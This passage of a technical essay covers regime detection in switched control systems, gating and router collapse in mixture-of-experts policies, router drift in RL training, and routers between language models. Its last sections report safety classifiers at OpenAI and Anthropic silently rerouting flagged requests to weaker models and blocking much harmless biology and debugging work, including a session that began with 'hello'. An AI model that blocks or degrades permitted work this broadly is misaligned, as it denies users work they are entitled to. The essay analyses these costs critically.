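If *D* is zero, no detector can recognise the change, however long it waits. A system is *mode-observable* if its commands and measurements determine the regime. This property depends on the controller as well as the system. For example, the control *u* = −3*x* in the previous section made d*x*/d*t* = 4*x* + 2*u* and d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u* behave identically.

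Baglietto, Battistelli and Tesi (2013), in *Hybrid Controllers for Mode-Observability of Switching Linear Systems*, study which controllers avoid this problem in linear systems with one command and one measurement. They call a controller *discerning* for a pair of regimes if, while it is acting, the two regimes cannot produce the same commands and measurements over any interval. This must hold for every starting state except the one where everything is zero, because a linear system at rest produces no signal in either regime.

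Their test compares the eigenvalues of the two closed loops. If measurements reveal each regime's full state and the controller has no redundant internal states, the controller is discerning exactly when the loops have no eigenvalue in common. If they shared one, both loops could start in a motion that grows or decays at the rate it sets. The controller would relate the command to the measurement identically in both, so the data would be the same.

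In the example, the control *u* = −*kx* gives growth rates of 4 − 2*k* and 1 − *k*. These are equal only at *k* = 3, so every other gain is discerning.

Baglietto and colleagues prove that a discerning controller exists if and only if the full state can be determined from the measurements in each regime, the regimes respond differently to commands, and they share no dynamics that commands cannot influence.

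Knowing that a discerning controller exists is of little practical use by itself, because that controller might not stabilise the system. The paper therefore also proves that, under the same conditions, almost every controller is discerning, a property called genericity. For a controller that multiplies the measurement by a fixed gain, at most a finite number of gains fail. For a controller with internal states, the exceptions lie on a finite number of flat surfaces in the space of its coefficients. If a stabilising controller hides a pair of regimes, an engineer can therefore change its coefficients slightly to make it discerning without losing stability.

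With noise, the regimes may still be hard to tell apart when *k* is only slightly away from an exception. At *k* = 3.1, the growth rates in the example are −2.2 and −2.1, and two responses that start from the same deviation never differ by more than 1.7% of that initial deviation. At *k* = 4, the difference reaches about 11%. The theorem guarantees that the regimes differ, but the engineer still has to calculate *D* to find how long a detector needs to tell them apart.

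### Regimes that look the same at a constant set-point

A regime can also be hidden while the system's output is constant. For example, two motors may need the same voltage for a given speed but have different inertia. Once either motor has settled at that speed, its voltage and speed are no longer enough to identify it.

In *Set-point Tracking in Mode-Observable Switching Linear Systems* (2011), the same three researchers argue that the supervisor doesn't need to recognise the regime in this situation. They only require the regimes to be distinguishable away from steady state, so that a new set-point or a disturbance will expose the difference.

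The supervisor collects data over intervals of length *T*. For each regime, it finds the starting state that best fits the recorded commands and tracking errors, then measures the remaining mismatch. At the end of the interval, it switches to the controller for the regime with the smallest mismatch. Without noise, the true regime fits perfectly if it has been active for the whole interval.

Baglietto and colleagues prove that the state stays bounded if the average time between regime changes exceeds

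(ln μ + 2 ln θ + 2*T*(λ + ρ)) / λ.

The state decays at rate λ under the matched controller and grows at a rate of at most ρ under a mismatched one, while μ and θ allow for temporary growth. This resembles the earlier dwell-time formula with a delay of 2*T*. A regime change partway through an interval mixes data from both regimes, so the supervisor may need all of the next interval to identify the new regime. With the reversible system's rates and *T* = 0.1 seconds, the limit is again 0.6 seconds.

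The proof covers a system without noise, where *T* could in principle be as short as the designer likes. With noise, *T* must be long enough to collect the evidence the CUSUM calculation requires.

### Active probing

A supervisor can also make regimes easier to distinguish by adding a test signal to the command, which is called *active probing*. Sun and Jadbabaie's small random signal is an example. Probing can reveal the regime even when the system is otherwise at rest, but it also disturbs the system. Baglietto and colleagues warn that this may destroy the regulation the controller is meant to provide, which is one reason they are interested in discerning controllers.

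In a linear system, doubling the amplitude of the probe doubles the difference between the regimes' responses and makes *D* four times as large. By the delay formula, detection then takes a quarter of the time. The energy used per detection, which is the probe's squared amplitude times its duration, therefore stays the same, but the stronger probe pushes the system further. Continuous probing uses much more energy in total because it also disturbs the system when the regime has not changed.

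It is therefore more efficient to probe only when there is reason to suspect a change, as the controller in *Data-driven mode detection and stabilization of unknown switched linear systems* does.

*Using data informativity for online stabilization of unknown switched linear systems* (2022) simulates a similar controller on a system with five state variables and three inputs. The regime changes every 8 time units on average, more often than the paper's stability condition allows. The state still converges toward zero, but the probing causes small oscillations around zero. The stability condition can therefore be stricter than necessary, but a single simulated run does not establish a less strict one.

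A designer can also limit the probe's energy and let an optimiser choose its shape. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) does this for a feedback-controlled system with five candidate models, whose parameters differ in steps of about 0.5%. In simulation, the method identifies the correct model after 400 time steps while the outputs still roughly follow their set-points. At 100 steps a second this would take 4 seconds, far too long for the reversible system. But regimes this similar may not need different controllers, so the engineer should check the table of controllers and regimes before adding a probe to distinguish them.

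### A bank of filters

*Multimode Diagnosis for Switched Affine Systems with Noisy Measurement* (Dong, Sharifi Kolarijani and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) designs a recogniser for systems that are linear apart from a constant external input, such as a set-point or the outdoor temperature. The method needs a model of each regime and one filter for each pairing of a controller and a regime, so three controllers and three regimes require nine filters.

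Each filter turns the measurements into a single number, the *residual*, which should be close to zero only when the filter's own pairing is active. When that pairing is active, the external input must have no effect on the residual. In any other regime, once the system has settled, the input must shift the residual by at least the input's own size. Among the filters that meet both requirements, an optimiser looks for the one whose residual is least affected by noise. The exact problem is hard, so Dong and colleagues replace it with a stricter version that standard software can solve.

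The supervisor knows which controller is acting, so it compares only the residuals for that controller. It switches when exactly one of them is within a threshold of zero and that residual belongs to a different regime. If none or several are within the threshold, it keeps the current controller. After a switch, it waits a set time because the change of controller disturbs the residuals.

The method can also identify regimes in which the acting controller destabilises the system. The matching filter cancels the effect of the growing state on its residual, while the residuals of the other filters move away from zero. This requires an accurate model, because any error in the cancellation would grow with the state.

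The false-alarm guarantee is that, once the initial disturbance has died down, the probability that the matching residual is outside the threshold at any given moment is at most β, which the designer chooses. The part of the threshold that allows for noise is proportional to √(2 ln(2/β)), so reducing β from 5% to one in a million only doubles that part. Earlier thresholds based on Chebyshev's inequality grow with √(1/β), so the same reduction would make them more than 200 times larger. The improvement requires noise whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a bell curve, or rarer.

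With a higher threshold, several residuals are more likely to fall within it, which prevents the supervisor from identifying the regime. The external input must therefore be large enough to keep the other residuals outside the threshold. The guarantee also assumes that this input stays constant between regime changes and that the system has time to settle before the next change. Because β applies to a single moment, it does not directly give the average time between false alarms.

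Dong and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated system with three regimes, running each of the six possible changes 1,000 times with β = 5%. The supervisor took 5 to 7 steps on average to identify the new regime, and the calculated estimates were the same or one step longer. It chose the wrong regime in at most 0.3% of the runs for any change.

The second simulation models a heating system with two pumps and four rooms, measured every 5 minutes. In the first fault, a stuck valve halves the heat transfer from one pump and a room sensor reads 10% too low. The filters detect a problem after 5 minutes and identify the fault after 15. The second fault affects only the other pump and barely changes the measured temperatures. The filters detect it after 10 minutes and identify it after 20.

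A method tested for comparison reports a fault only when no permitted noise could explain the measurements. It detects the first fault as quickly as the filters but misses the second.

These results show that the filters can recognise subtle changes, but not whether the delay endangers a control loop. The heating model has no feedback controller, and every mismatched pairing in the three-regime example is stable.

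### Whether the system stays stable when the delay is random

Noise makes the filters' detection delay vary from one regime change to the next. Dong and colleagues leave the effect of this random delay on stability for future work. As of October 2026, no published stability proof appears to use the delay distribution of their filters, although research on related systems partly explains how random delay affects stability.

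Twenty years earlier, Mahmoud had derived a sufficient condition for the stability of linear systems with randomly changing regimes and random detection delays, and shown that large delays can destroy stability. *Stability analysis of a class of hybrid stochastic retarded systems* (2014) finds that stability is guaranteed if regime changes are rare enough, for a class of systems in which the regime changes at random and the controller switches late. This guarantee cannot hold for every distribution of delays. For example, in the reversible system with an exponentially distributed delay averaging 0.2 seconds, no spacing between changes was long enough for mean-square stability.

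CUSUM's delays have a shorter tail than that. Suppose the reversible system uses CUSUM with a threshold of 9.21 at 100 samples a second, and each regime change shifts the sensor reading by one standard deviation, whatever the value of *x*. The average delay is then about 0.19 seconds. If the matched time is exponentially distributed, the expected square of *x* decays when that time averages more than about 1.2 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a fixed delay of 0.2 seconds.

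If the shift is only half a standard deviation, however, no spacing between regime changes is long enough for mean-square stability. During a long delay, the probability that CUSUM has still not raised an alarm falls by about 4% per sample, while *x*² grows by about 8%, so the longer the delay, the more it contributes to the expected square. With this threshold and sampling rate, mean-square stability is possible only if the shift is at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

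A detector that uses the reversible system's prediction errors, which grow with *x*, would be less likely to have very long delays than one that uses a sensor reading independent of *x*.

An engineer can make the same comparison for the filter bank by simulating many regime changes and checking whether long delays become rare faster than the squared state grows. A thousand runs per change, as in Dong and colleagues' example, are enough to estimate the average delay but may be too few for this comparison.

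## Learned gates in robot and control policies

A learned gate is a neural network that weights or selects experts. Researchers call the gate and its experts together a mixture of experts. Learned gates are attractive for tasks such as handling cloth, where accurate equations are hard to obtain. But without such equations, the engineer cannot calculate in advance what will happen if the gate chooses the wrong expert.

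### How a gate chooses

The gate receives measurements, often including recent history, and computes a score *z*ᵢ for each expert. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = *e*^(*z*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*z*₁) + … + *e*^(*z*ₖ)).

Scores of 2, 1 and −1 give weights of about 71%, 26% and 3%. If the three experts propose commands of 1, −1 and 0.5, *soft weighting* produces their weighted average, about 0.46. *Hard* or *top-k* selection keeps only the *k* experts with the highest weights. With *k* = 1, only the first expert is kept, so the command is 1.

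Agyei and Sarhadi (2026), in *Generalist AI Control*, use soft weighting in a single network that controls 25 different systems, including a small quadrotor and a model of a Boeing 747. Three experts each propose the next three commands, and the gate averages their proposals. The network receives the last eight steps of the state and the reference, along with a tag that identifies the system, so it doesn't have to recognise which one it is controlling.

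*MoRE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to select a single expert. Each expert predicts how an object will move when a robot's tool touches it, and a planner uses the predictions to compare possible actions. The three experts cover pushing rigid objects, pushing deformable objects and grasping deformable objects. The gate infers which case applies from eight steps of past motion. If it selects the wrong expert, the planner could treat a soft toy as a rigid box.

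### How the gate and experts learn together

Joint training adjusts the gate and the experts using the same examples. With soft weighting, each example corrects an expert in proportion to the weight the gate gives that expert. An expert that happens to start out slightly better on some inputs gains weight there, learns more from those inputs and improves further. Experts can specialise in this way without anyone assigning them a regime.

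Zhu and colleagues do assign regimes. Their training data are labelled, and the training loss penalises selecting the wrong expert. They first train the gate and experts separately in simulation, then together on real and simulated data.

*Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids the work of labelling. Its gate learns which observations each expert handles well, and each expert trains mainly on those. Earlier work updated the experts one after another and separately from the gate. When Shen and colleagues tried this with a larger network whose experts share parameters, training became severely unstable, so they update the experts and the gate together.

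Without labels, a wrong choice is harder to define. Agyei and Sarhadi measured the average gate weights in a version of their controller with five experts. One expert received 98% of the weight for the Boeing 747 and 95% for the quadrotor. Another received about 45% for both a damped oscillator and a system that initially responds in the wrong direction. The experts had clearly specialised, but no expert is the correct one for a given system, so the gate has no accuracy to measure. An engineer can only test whether a different weighting would have controlled the system better.

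### Experts outside their training data

Specialisation makes an expert useful, but also makes it unpredictable when the gate selects it by mistake. With hard selection, an expert is trained only on the inputs the gate sends it, so training has had little effect on its output in the situations where it is wrongly selected.

The gate may be unreliable in unfamiliar states too. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so the gate cannot reject every expert. It can also become more confident as the state moves further from the training data. For example, if two experts' scores differ by 0.5, the higher-scoring expert gets a weight of 62%. If that difference grows in proportion to the deviation from the training data, the weight rises to 82% at three times the deviation and over 99% at ten times, even if the gate has chosen the wrong expert.

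Zhu and colleagues measured their gate's accuracy in 50 random interactions for each of three categories. It selected the right expert 95.4% of the time when pushing rigid objects, 94.9% when manipulating deformable toys and 99.8% when grasping soft objects. These percentages presumably count individual time steps, because counting 50 whole interactions could only give multiples of 2%. Steps within one interaction are not independent.

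An error rate of about 5% could therefore mean brief mistakes spread over many interactions, or two or three interactions that were wrong throughout. For the reversible system, whether a 5% error rate was safe depended on which of these occurred. If whole interactions were wrong, the standard error of the measured accuracy would also be about 3 percentage points.

To find the cost of such errors, the researchers could run every expert in every regime, which would be the learned counterpart of the table of controllers and regimes. Zhu and colleagues instead compare whole models. The following figures are root-mean-square prediction errors:

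| Version of the model | Rigid, pushed | Deformable, pushed | Deformable, grasped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model with gate | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| Separate experts, regime known | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| One expert for everything | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Soft gate without regime labels | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| No training on its own predictions | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.047 |

The separate experts in the second row are never wrongly chosen, yet the gated model predicts grasped objects better than they do. Differences in training must therefore also affect the results, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of gate errors. The soft gate does worse than the hard one in all three categories, but it also lacked the labels, so the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible.

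*VER* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to forcing a choice of experts. Its experts process camera images and pass visual features to a network that controls a robot. In some tests, the researchers fixed the selection to the experts that imitate one vision model. In a simulated task of moving a ball with a robotic hand, the success rate was 38% to 42% with the three fixed selections and 56% with the best learned gate. In a pen-turning task, it was 73% to 80% with the fixed selections and 81% with the best learned gate.

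These figures probably understate the effect of a sudden error. The control network could adapt to each fixed selection during training, but it would have no time to adapt to a wrong choice during operation. A more direct test would impose a wrong expert on a running system and count the falls or failed tasks. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Agyei and Sarhadi report such a test, although an engineer could easily run one on the generalist controller by supplying the wrong tag.

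### Errors that lead to more errors

If the gate picks the wrong expert, that expert can move the system into states where the gate is less accurate and picks wrongly again. Similarly, the earlier recogniser was right 99% of the time near zero but failed after a large disturbance.

The model of Zhu and colleagues could have a similar loop during prediction. It adds each predicted position to the history used for the next prediction, and the gate chooses an expert again at every step. If the gate wrongly chooses an expert for deformable objects and that expert predicts that a box bends, the gate's next input includes the bend, which could make it choose a deformable expert again.

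Zhu and colleagues train their model on sequences of its own predictions to prepare it for its own errors. When the model is trained only on recorded positions instead, its prediction error rises by 41% for rigid objects, 46% for deformable objects that the robot pushes and 81% for those it grasps. This shows that errors accumulate even over three steps, but not how much of the increase comes from the gate, since each expert's own errors accumulate too.

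The planner limits the drift by measuring the object again and replanning after each action. Before planning starts, the robot makes a few random movements, because the gate cannot distinguish a rigid object from a deformable one until the object has moved. This is active probing, as in the previous section. But the model's description of the object still omits some differences. Zhu and colleagues point out that an empty bottle and a full one may look the same but move differently.

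The evidence on actual control is limited. In ten simulated planning trials, the robot succeeded five times with the proposed model and twice with a competing one. With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Flicker near a boundary

When two experts have nearly equal scores, a small amount of noise can change which one a hard gate selects. Suppose one expert scores higher on average and the difference between the scores has independent noise at each step. If the average lead equals one standard deviation of the noise, the gate selects the other expert 16% of the time and switches experts at 27% of the steps, which is nearly three switches a second at ten choices a second. With a lead of three standard deviations, the gate switches about once every 37 seconds.

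Random selection causes further switching. When the policy runs, Shen and colleagues' algorithm draws an expert at random according to the gate's probabilities. If the gate assigns 80% to one expert and 20% to another, successive draws differ 32% of the time, even when the observation hasn't changed. Always choosing the most probable expert would remove this source of switching.

A soft gate reacts more smoothly. With two experts, a change of 0.2 in the difference between their scores moves the command by at most 5% of the gap between their proposals, whereas a hard gate may move it by the whole gap. (Whether the blended command is safe is a separate question.)

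In *CoRDE*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier robot policies for unpredictable "routing jitter". (Many researchers call a gate inside a model a router.) They attribute the jitter to experts that specialise purely by statistics and so have no meaningful boundaries between their tasks. To provide such boundaries, *CoRDE* uses a second network, pretrained and then frozen, to sort observations into concepts such as the stages of a task. A learned table converts these concepts into a probability for each expert, called the prior.

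In operation, the gate adds β times the logarithm of the prior to each expert's score, where β sets the prior's influence. With two experts, a prior of 90% to 10% and a β of 0.5, the favoured expert gains 1.1 over the other. If the gate's own scores for the two are nearly equal, a fluctuation of 0.2 in those scores no longer changes which expert it selects.

The prior gives an advantage to the expert that the concept network favours, whereas hysteresis favours the expert already acting. If the concept network flickers, the gate may therefore flicker with it. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the experts change with or without the prior, but they report that adding it raises average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, from 79% to 87%. This improvement may not come from less flicker, because the prior also affects how the experts divide the work during training.

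### Collapse onto a few experts

Researchers use the term router collapse for a gate that always chooses the same expert, a failure that can begin early in training. The gate never flickers between experts, but the one it chooses has to handle every regime, which no single controller could do in the reversible system.

Wang and colleagues explain how top-*k* selection causes it. Their policy has six experts in each of three layers, and the gate selects two for each patch of the image. The gradient of the training loss with respect to an expert's score is

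*p*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ*q*ᵢ − *q*),

where *m*ᵢ is 1 if the gate selected the expert and 0 if it did not. The number *q*ᵢ indicates how the loss would change if the output moved in the direction of that expert's output, and *q* is the same measure for the combined output.

For a selected expert, the gradient depends on the difference between its output and the combined output. The expert's score rises if moving the combined output towards the expert's would reduce the loss. For an unselected expert, the gradient is −*p*ᵢ*q*, which does not contain the expert's output, so the gate cannot learn that this expert would have done better.

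The gate is much smaller than the control network that uses the experts' output, so its selections can become fixed before that network has learned anything useful. Small random differences at the start of training then determine which experts remain in use. In some of Wang and colleagues' training runs, how often the gate selected each expert stopped changing after about 10 passes through the data, and different random starts led to different selections.

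To prevent this, Wang and colleagues begin with all six experts active and gradually reduce the number to two, a method they call top-*k* annealing. Over ten random starts, average success in the ball task rose from 47.6% to 56.4%, about three times the standard error of the difference. In the pen task it rose from 78.0% to 80.8%, an increase close to one standard error that could be due to chance.

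Huang and colleagues address the same problem by training the gate towards a target instead of directly on the task. For each example, the target combines the prior with a measure of how well each expert reproduces an existing policy's actions. The prior counts for more when the concept network is confident. Without this target, success on LIBERO falls from 87% to 62%.

The effective number of experts also measures collapse. It is 1 if the gate always uses the same expert and equals the total number of experts if the gate uses them all equally. It is 3.6 for the full method and 1.1 without the target. The collapsed gate also makes its individual choices with the most certainty, so high confidence may mean that a gate no longer distinguishes between situations.

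The effective number of experts doesn't always predict success, though. When Huang and colleagues keep the prior's influence fixed, the effective number falls to 1.4, but success on LIBERO is still 82%. Without the prior, the effective number is 2.9 and success is slightly lower, at 79%. On D3IL, a second benchmark, success is higher without the prior, at 76% compared with 67% when its influence is fixed.

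The generalist controller may have partially collapsed. In the five-expert version, three experts received little weight for any system, and five experts performed only marginally better than three. Reducing the number to one had a much larger effect, raising the quadrotor's mean squared error from 0.059 to 3.98, about 67-fold. But removing experts also makes the network smaller. When Agyei and Sarhadi kept three experts and halved the width of the network's layers, the same error rose about 23-fold, so much of the benefit of extra experts may come from size. When Zhu and colleagues kept their models roughly equal in size, using a single expert increased prediction error by 17% to 42%.

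Another common remedy is to penalise unequal use of the experts. Huang and colleagues object that this distorts the naturally uneven distribution of tasks. For example, an expert for a fault that makes up 1% of the data should be active about 1% of the time. If training loses this expert, average success may fall by at most one percentage point, even though the system can no longer handle the fault. An engineer has to test each regime separately to detect such a loss.

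### Router drift in reinforcement learning

Collapse can happen even when the gate selects the same experts while producing data and while learning from them. In reinforcement learning, the selections may differ. A model first generates responses and receives a reward for each. The training software then processes the recorded responses again and adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. *Router drift* occurs when the same response passes through different experts in these two stages.

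*Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three causes of router drift in the training of language models. The software that generates responses may use different numerical precision from the training software. The model may be updated several times on one batch, so later updates use responses from an older version. Generation and training may also run in parallel, so the responses come from an older version from the start. With top-*k* selection, a tiny difference in scores is enough to replace one expert with another.

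As a result, training may not directly correct the experts that helped produce a response, while correcting others that did not contribute to it. In control terms, a controller is reinforced or penalised for a command that another controller issued.

A standard correction called truncated importance sampling scales the influence of each word fragment, or token, by the ratio of its probabilities in the two versions of the model, up to a limit. But a change of experts may not affect these probabilities. If two experts produce the same output for an input, swapping them leaves every probability unchanged but still sends the correction to a different expert.

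The Rollout Routing Replay method reuses during training the experts recorded during generation. Jin and colleagues show that this can bias the update, because experts that the current gate would select receive no direct correction if they were not selected during generation.

Their own method discards the responses with the most drift, without changing the current gate's selections. For each layer, it calculates each expert's share of all selections during generation and during training. The drift is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If two experts handle 60% and 40% of the selections during generation but 50% each during training, the drift is 0.1. The method averages the drift over all layers and discards the 8% of responses with the highest average among those of similar length.

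The score can miss drift because it compares only total shares. If one token moves from the first expert to the second and another moves the opposite way, the total shares stay the same.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 30 billion parameters, always together with truncated importance sampling. The table shows the highest accuracy, in per cent, that each method reached during training on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles:

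| Training set-up | AIME, sampling correction only | AIME, with drift control | ZebraLogic, sampling correction only | ZebraLogic, with drift control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update per batch | 80.0 | 78.5 | 66.1 | 73.9 |
| 4 updates per batch | 70.6 | 71.5 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| 16 updates per batch | 70.6 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 86.1 |
| Generation and training in parallel | 65.0 | 71.2 | 53.7 | 53.0 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that drift control helps more as the responses become more outdated, and the AIME results support this. On ZebraLogic, however, the improvement is about the same for 1 and 16 updates and disappears when generation and training run in parallel. In that set-up, Rollout Routing Replay scores slightly higher on ZebraLogic (53.9%) but lower on AIME 2024 (68.7%).

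None of the compared methods discards a random 8% of responses, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the gain comes from specifically discarding the ones with high drift. It does show that training can break down when it runs in parallel with generation and without correction. Rewards dropped sharply after about 100 steps and eventually became negative, while the average response shrank from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000.

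A robot policy with hard selection could drift in the same way if an older copy of the policy collects the training data. Jin and colleagues tested only reasoning tasks, so the size of the effect in robots is unknown.

### Proofs and success rates

None of the works by Zhu, Wang, Huang, Agyei, Jin and their colleagues proves closed-loop stability. Wang and colleagues prove the gradient formula that explains collapse, and Jin and colleagues prove that replaying old selections can bias an update. Huang and colleagues prove that the uncertainty of the target assignments approaches that of the prior as the prior's influence grows without limit. They also prove that when the experts imitate the original policy, the error of their combination is no greater than the weighted average of their individual errors. This result limits the imitation error at a given state but not how far the robot may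 drift as errors accumulate.

The rest of the evidence consists of average success rates, prediction errors and comparisons of tracking performance. Agyei and Sarhadi present the strongest evidence on control itself. Their network tracks step changes about as well as conventional controllers designed for each of the systems they report, and it also controlled the altitude of a real quadrotor. In one simulation with a tightly limited actuator, the conventional controller became unstable while the network did not. They still describe formal stability guarantees as an open problem, because existing methods for neural-network controllers usually apply to one system at a time.

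An engineer with a model of each regime can still check whether such a policy is stable under small deviations from the desired state. If an expert's output changes smoothly near that state, its command there is approximately a fixed gain times its inputs. These gains fill in the table of controllers and regimes, and the gate's measured error rates give the probabilities for Costa and colleagues' mean-square test. If the experts use eight steps of history, the model's state has to include all eight. With two measured variables and two regimes, the test then needs a matrix with 512 rows, which a computer can handle easily. A failed test is a good reason to reject the design, but a pass is valid only while the deviations stay small and the gate's error rates stay as measured.

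## Routers between language models

A router between language models chooses a whole model for each request, whereas a gate chooses among parts of one model. A *difficulty router* sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model, mainly to save money. A *risk router* uses a classifier to flag requests and sends those to a different model, usually one that would be less useful to an attacker. The regime here is the request's difficulty or risk, and the acting model is mismatched if the router misjudges it.

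### What a wrong choice costs

RouteLLM, a set of open-source difficulty routers, estimates the probability that the strong model would give a better answer than the weak one, and chooses the strong model if this probability reaches a threshold. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025), it was trained on 120,000 synthetic examples and about 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

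The best threshold depends on how much a wrong answer costs. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses hypothetical prices of 1.5 cents a request for a strong model and 0.06 cents for a cheap one. If a wrong answer costs 10 cents, the strong model is worth its price only when it is at least 14 percentage points more likely to be right. If a wrong answer costs $10, an advantage of 0.14 points is enough.

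At these prices, sending 5% of requests to the strong model is about 11 times cheaper than sending all of them. But the router has to pick the right 5%. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a router that cannot tell requests apart, choosing between a cheap model that is right 90% of the time and a strong one that is right 99% of the time. To reach 98% accuracy, this router must send 89% of requests to the strong model, which saves only about 11%. Its estimates of the cheap model's chance of being right could still be perfectly accurate, because 90% is the correct estimate for every request.

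An average can also hide a group of requests that always go wrong. In another example from Elbakoury and colleagues, the cheap model is right 99% of the time, but all its errors concern one type of question about drug interactions. A router that always chose the cheap model would meet a target of 99% accuracy and fail every patient who asked that type of question. They therefore recommend a separate quality target for each group of users or requests that matters.

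With a risk router, missing a dangerous request may be far more harmful than needlessly switching to a weaker model. If a company considers a miss 10,000 times worse, the router should flag any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. Nearly all requests near that threshold are harmless, so even an excellent classifier will produce many false alarms. A high number of false alarms may therefore reflect the company's choice of threshold as much as the quality of its classifier.

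### GPT-5's broken switcher

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a difficulty router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's system card, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as a request to think hard. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, presented it as a replacement for a menu of models that he called a "very confusing mess".

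Users soon complained that GPT-5 made simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* reports Altman's reply that "the autoswitcher broke and was out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some requests had not reached the reasoning model. Altman also announced changes to the boundary between the two models, so OpenAI evidently thought the router needed adjustment even when it was working.

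Many users also objected to losing control over which model they used. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, writes that OpenAI responded by restoring the older GPT-4o for paying users, fixing the routing and raising usage limits. She also quotes the head of an AI company who thought the real problem was that GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. Neither Axios nor Goldman reports how many requests went to the wrong model, so it is hard to tell how much of the disappointment the router caused.

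On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router's automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan, who now get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents this as a way to save money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* emphasises that people expect fast answers, even though slower ones are often better. A router that improves answers may still fail as a product if users dislike the wait.

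### Codex and suspected cyberattacks

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a risk router for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex. It was the first model the company treated as having high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated classifiers look for suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Vaughan (2026), a developer who blogs about Codex, reports that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol has the same fallback.

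OpenAI takes the precaution because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a system or from someone planning to break into it. The text of the request may not be enough to tell them apart, so a better classifier would not fully solve the problem. OpenAI therefore lets users verify their identity to regain access to the stronger model.

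The company admits that the classifier sometimes flags legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, mentions dozens of complaints about false positives on GitHub, where Codex users report faults. These complaints do not give an error rate without the total number of requests.

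Some users were also angry that they could not see the switch. In the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying user describes how Codex suddenly became slower and felt different, and how they then found GPT-5.2 named in the logs. OpenAI's documentation confirms that at first only an early test version of the Codex command-line program showed a notice.

A false alarm could affect much more than one request. OpenAI initially applied some checks to whole accounts and planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. According to Vaughan, repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired. In the stability calculations, a few recognition errors would then cause one long mismatch, which a count of false alarms would not show.

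### Fable 5's biology fallback

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded public version of its Mythos 5 model, with a much broader risk router. The router sent requests that its classifiers flagged to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and later to Opus 5. The safeguards covered cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at first.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two reasons. The company's tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and beneficial research can look very similar to dangerous research. For example, the developers of the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also wanted to release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier.

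Most of the early biology fallbacks therefore happened because the company had set the classifier to flag a wide range of harmless biology requests. The classifier identified these requests as intended, so the fallbacks were not recognition errors in the usual sense.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average is a poor guide to how often they trigger for people whose work involves biology. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays a complaint from Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling that a fallback occurred on the first turn of essentially every session, including one where he had typed only "hello!". The account is second-hand and covers one user, but it is compatible with Anthropic's figure, because a small share of all sessions can include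 nearly all the sessions of one group.

The fallback also made Fable 5 difficult to test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, independent testers could not fully evaluate the model, and every task in a test called ProgramBench triggered the fallback.

Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5, then brought it back with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The blog rentierdigital relays results from an outside project, BridgeMind, in which the system moved 9 of 12 debugging tasks to Opus 4.8 partway through. The debugging score dropped from 86.2 to 25.9, mainly because BridgeMind counted each rerouted task as a zero. The score therefore measures how often Fable 5 was available rather than how well Opus 4.8 finished the work.

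On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. It had rewritten the rules that define permitted content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results should rarely trigger a fallback, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do.

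The 85% figure measures fallbacks rather than errors. Anthropic did not say what share of the remaining fallbacks were needless, or how many dangerous requests the new classifier missed compared with the old one. It said only that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Outside readers can conclude that the service became more useful, but they have no figures to check the effect on safety.

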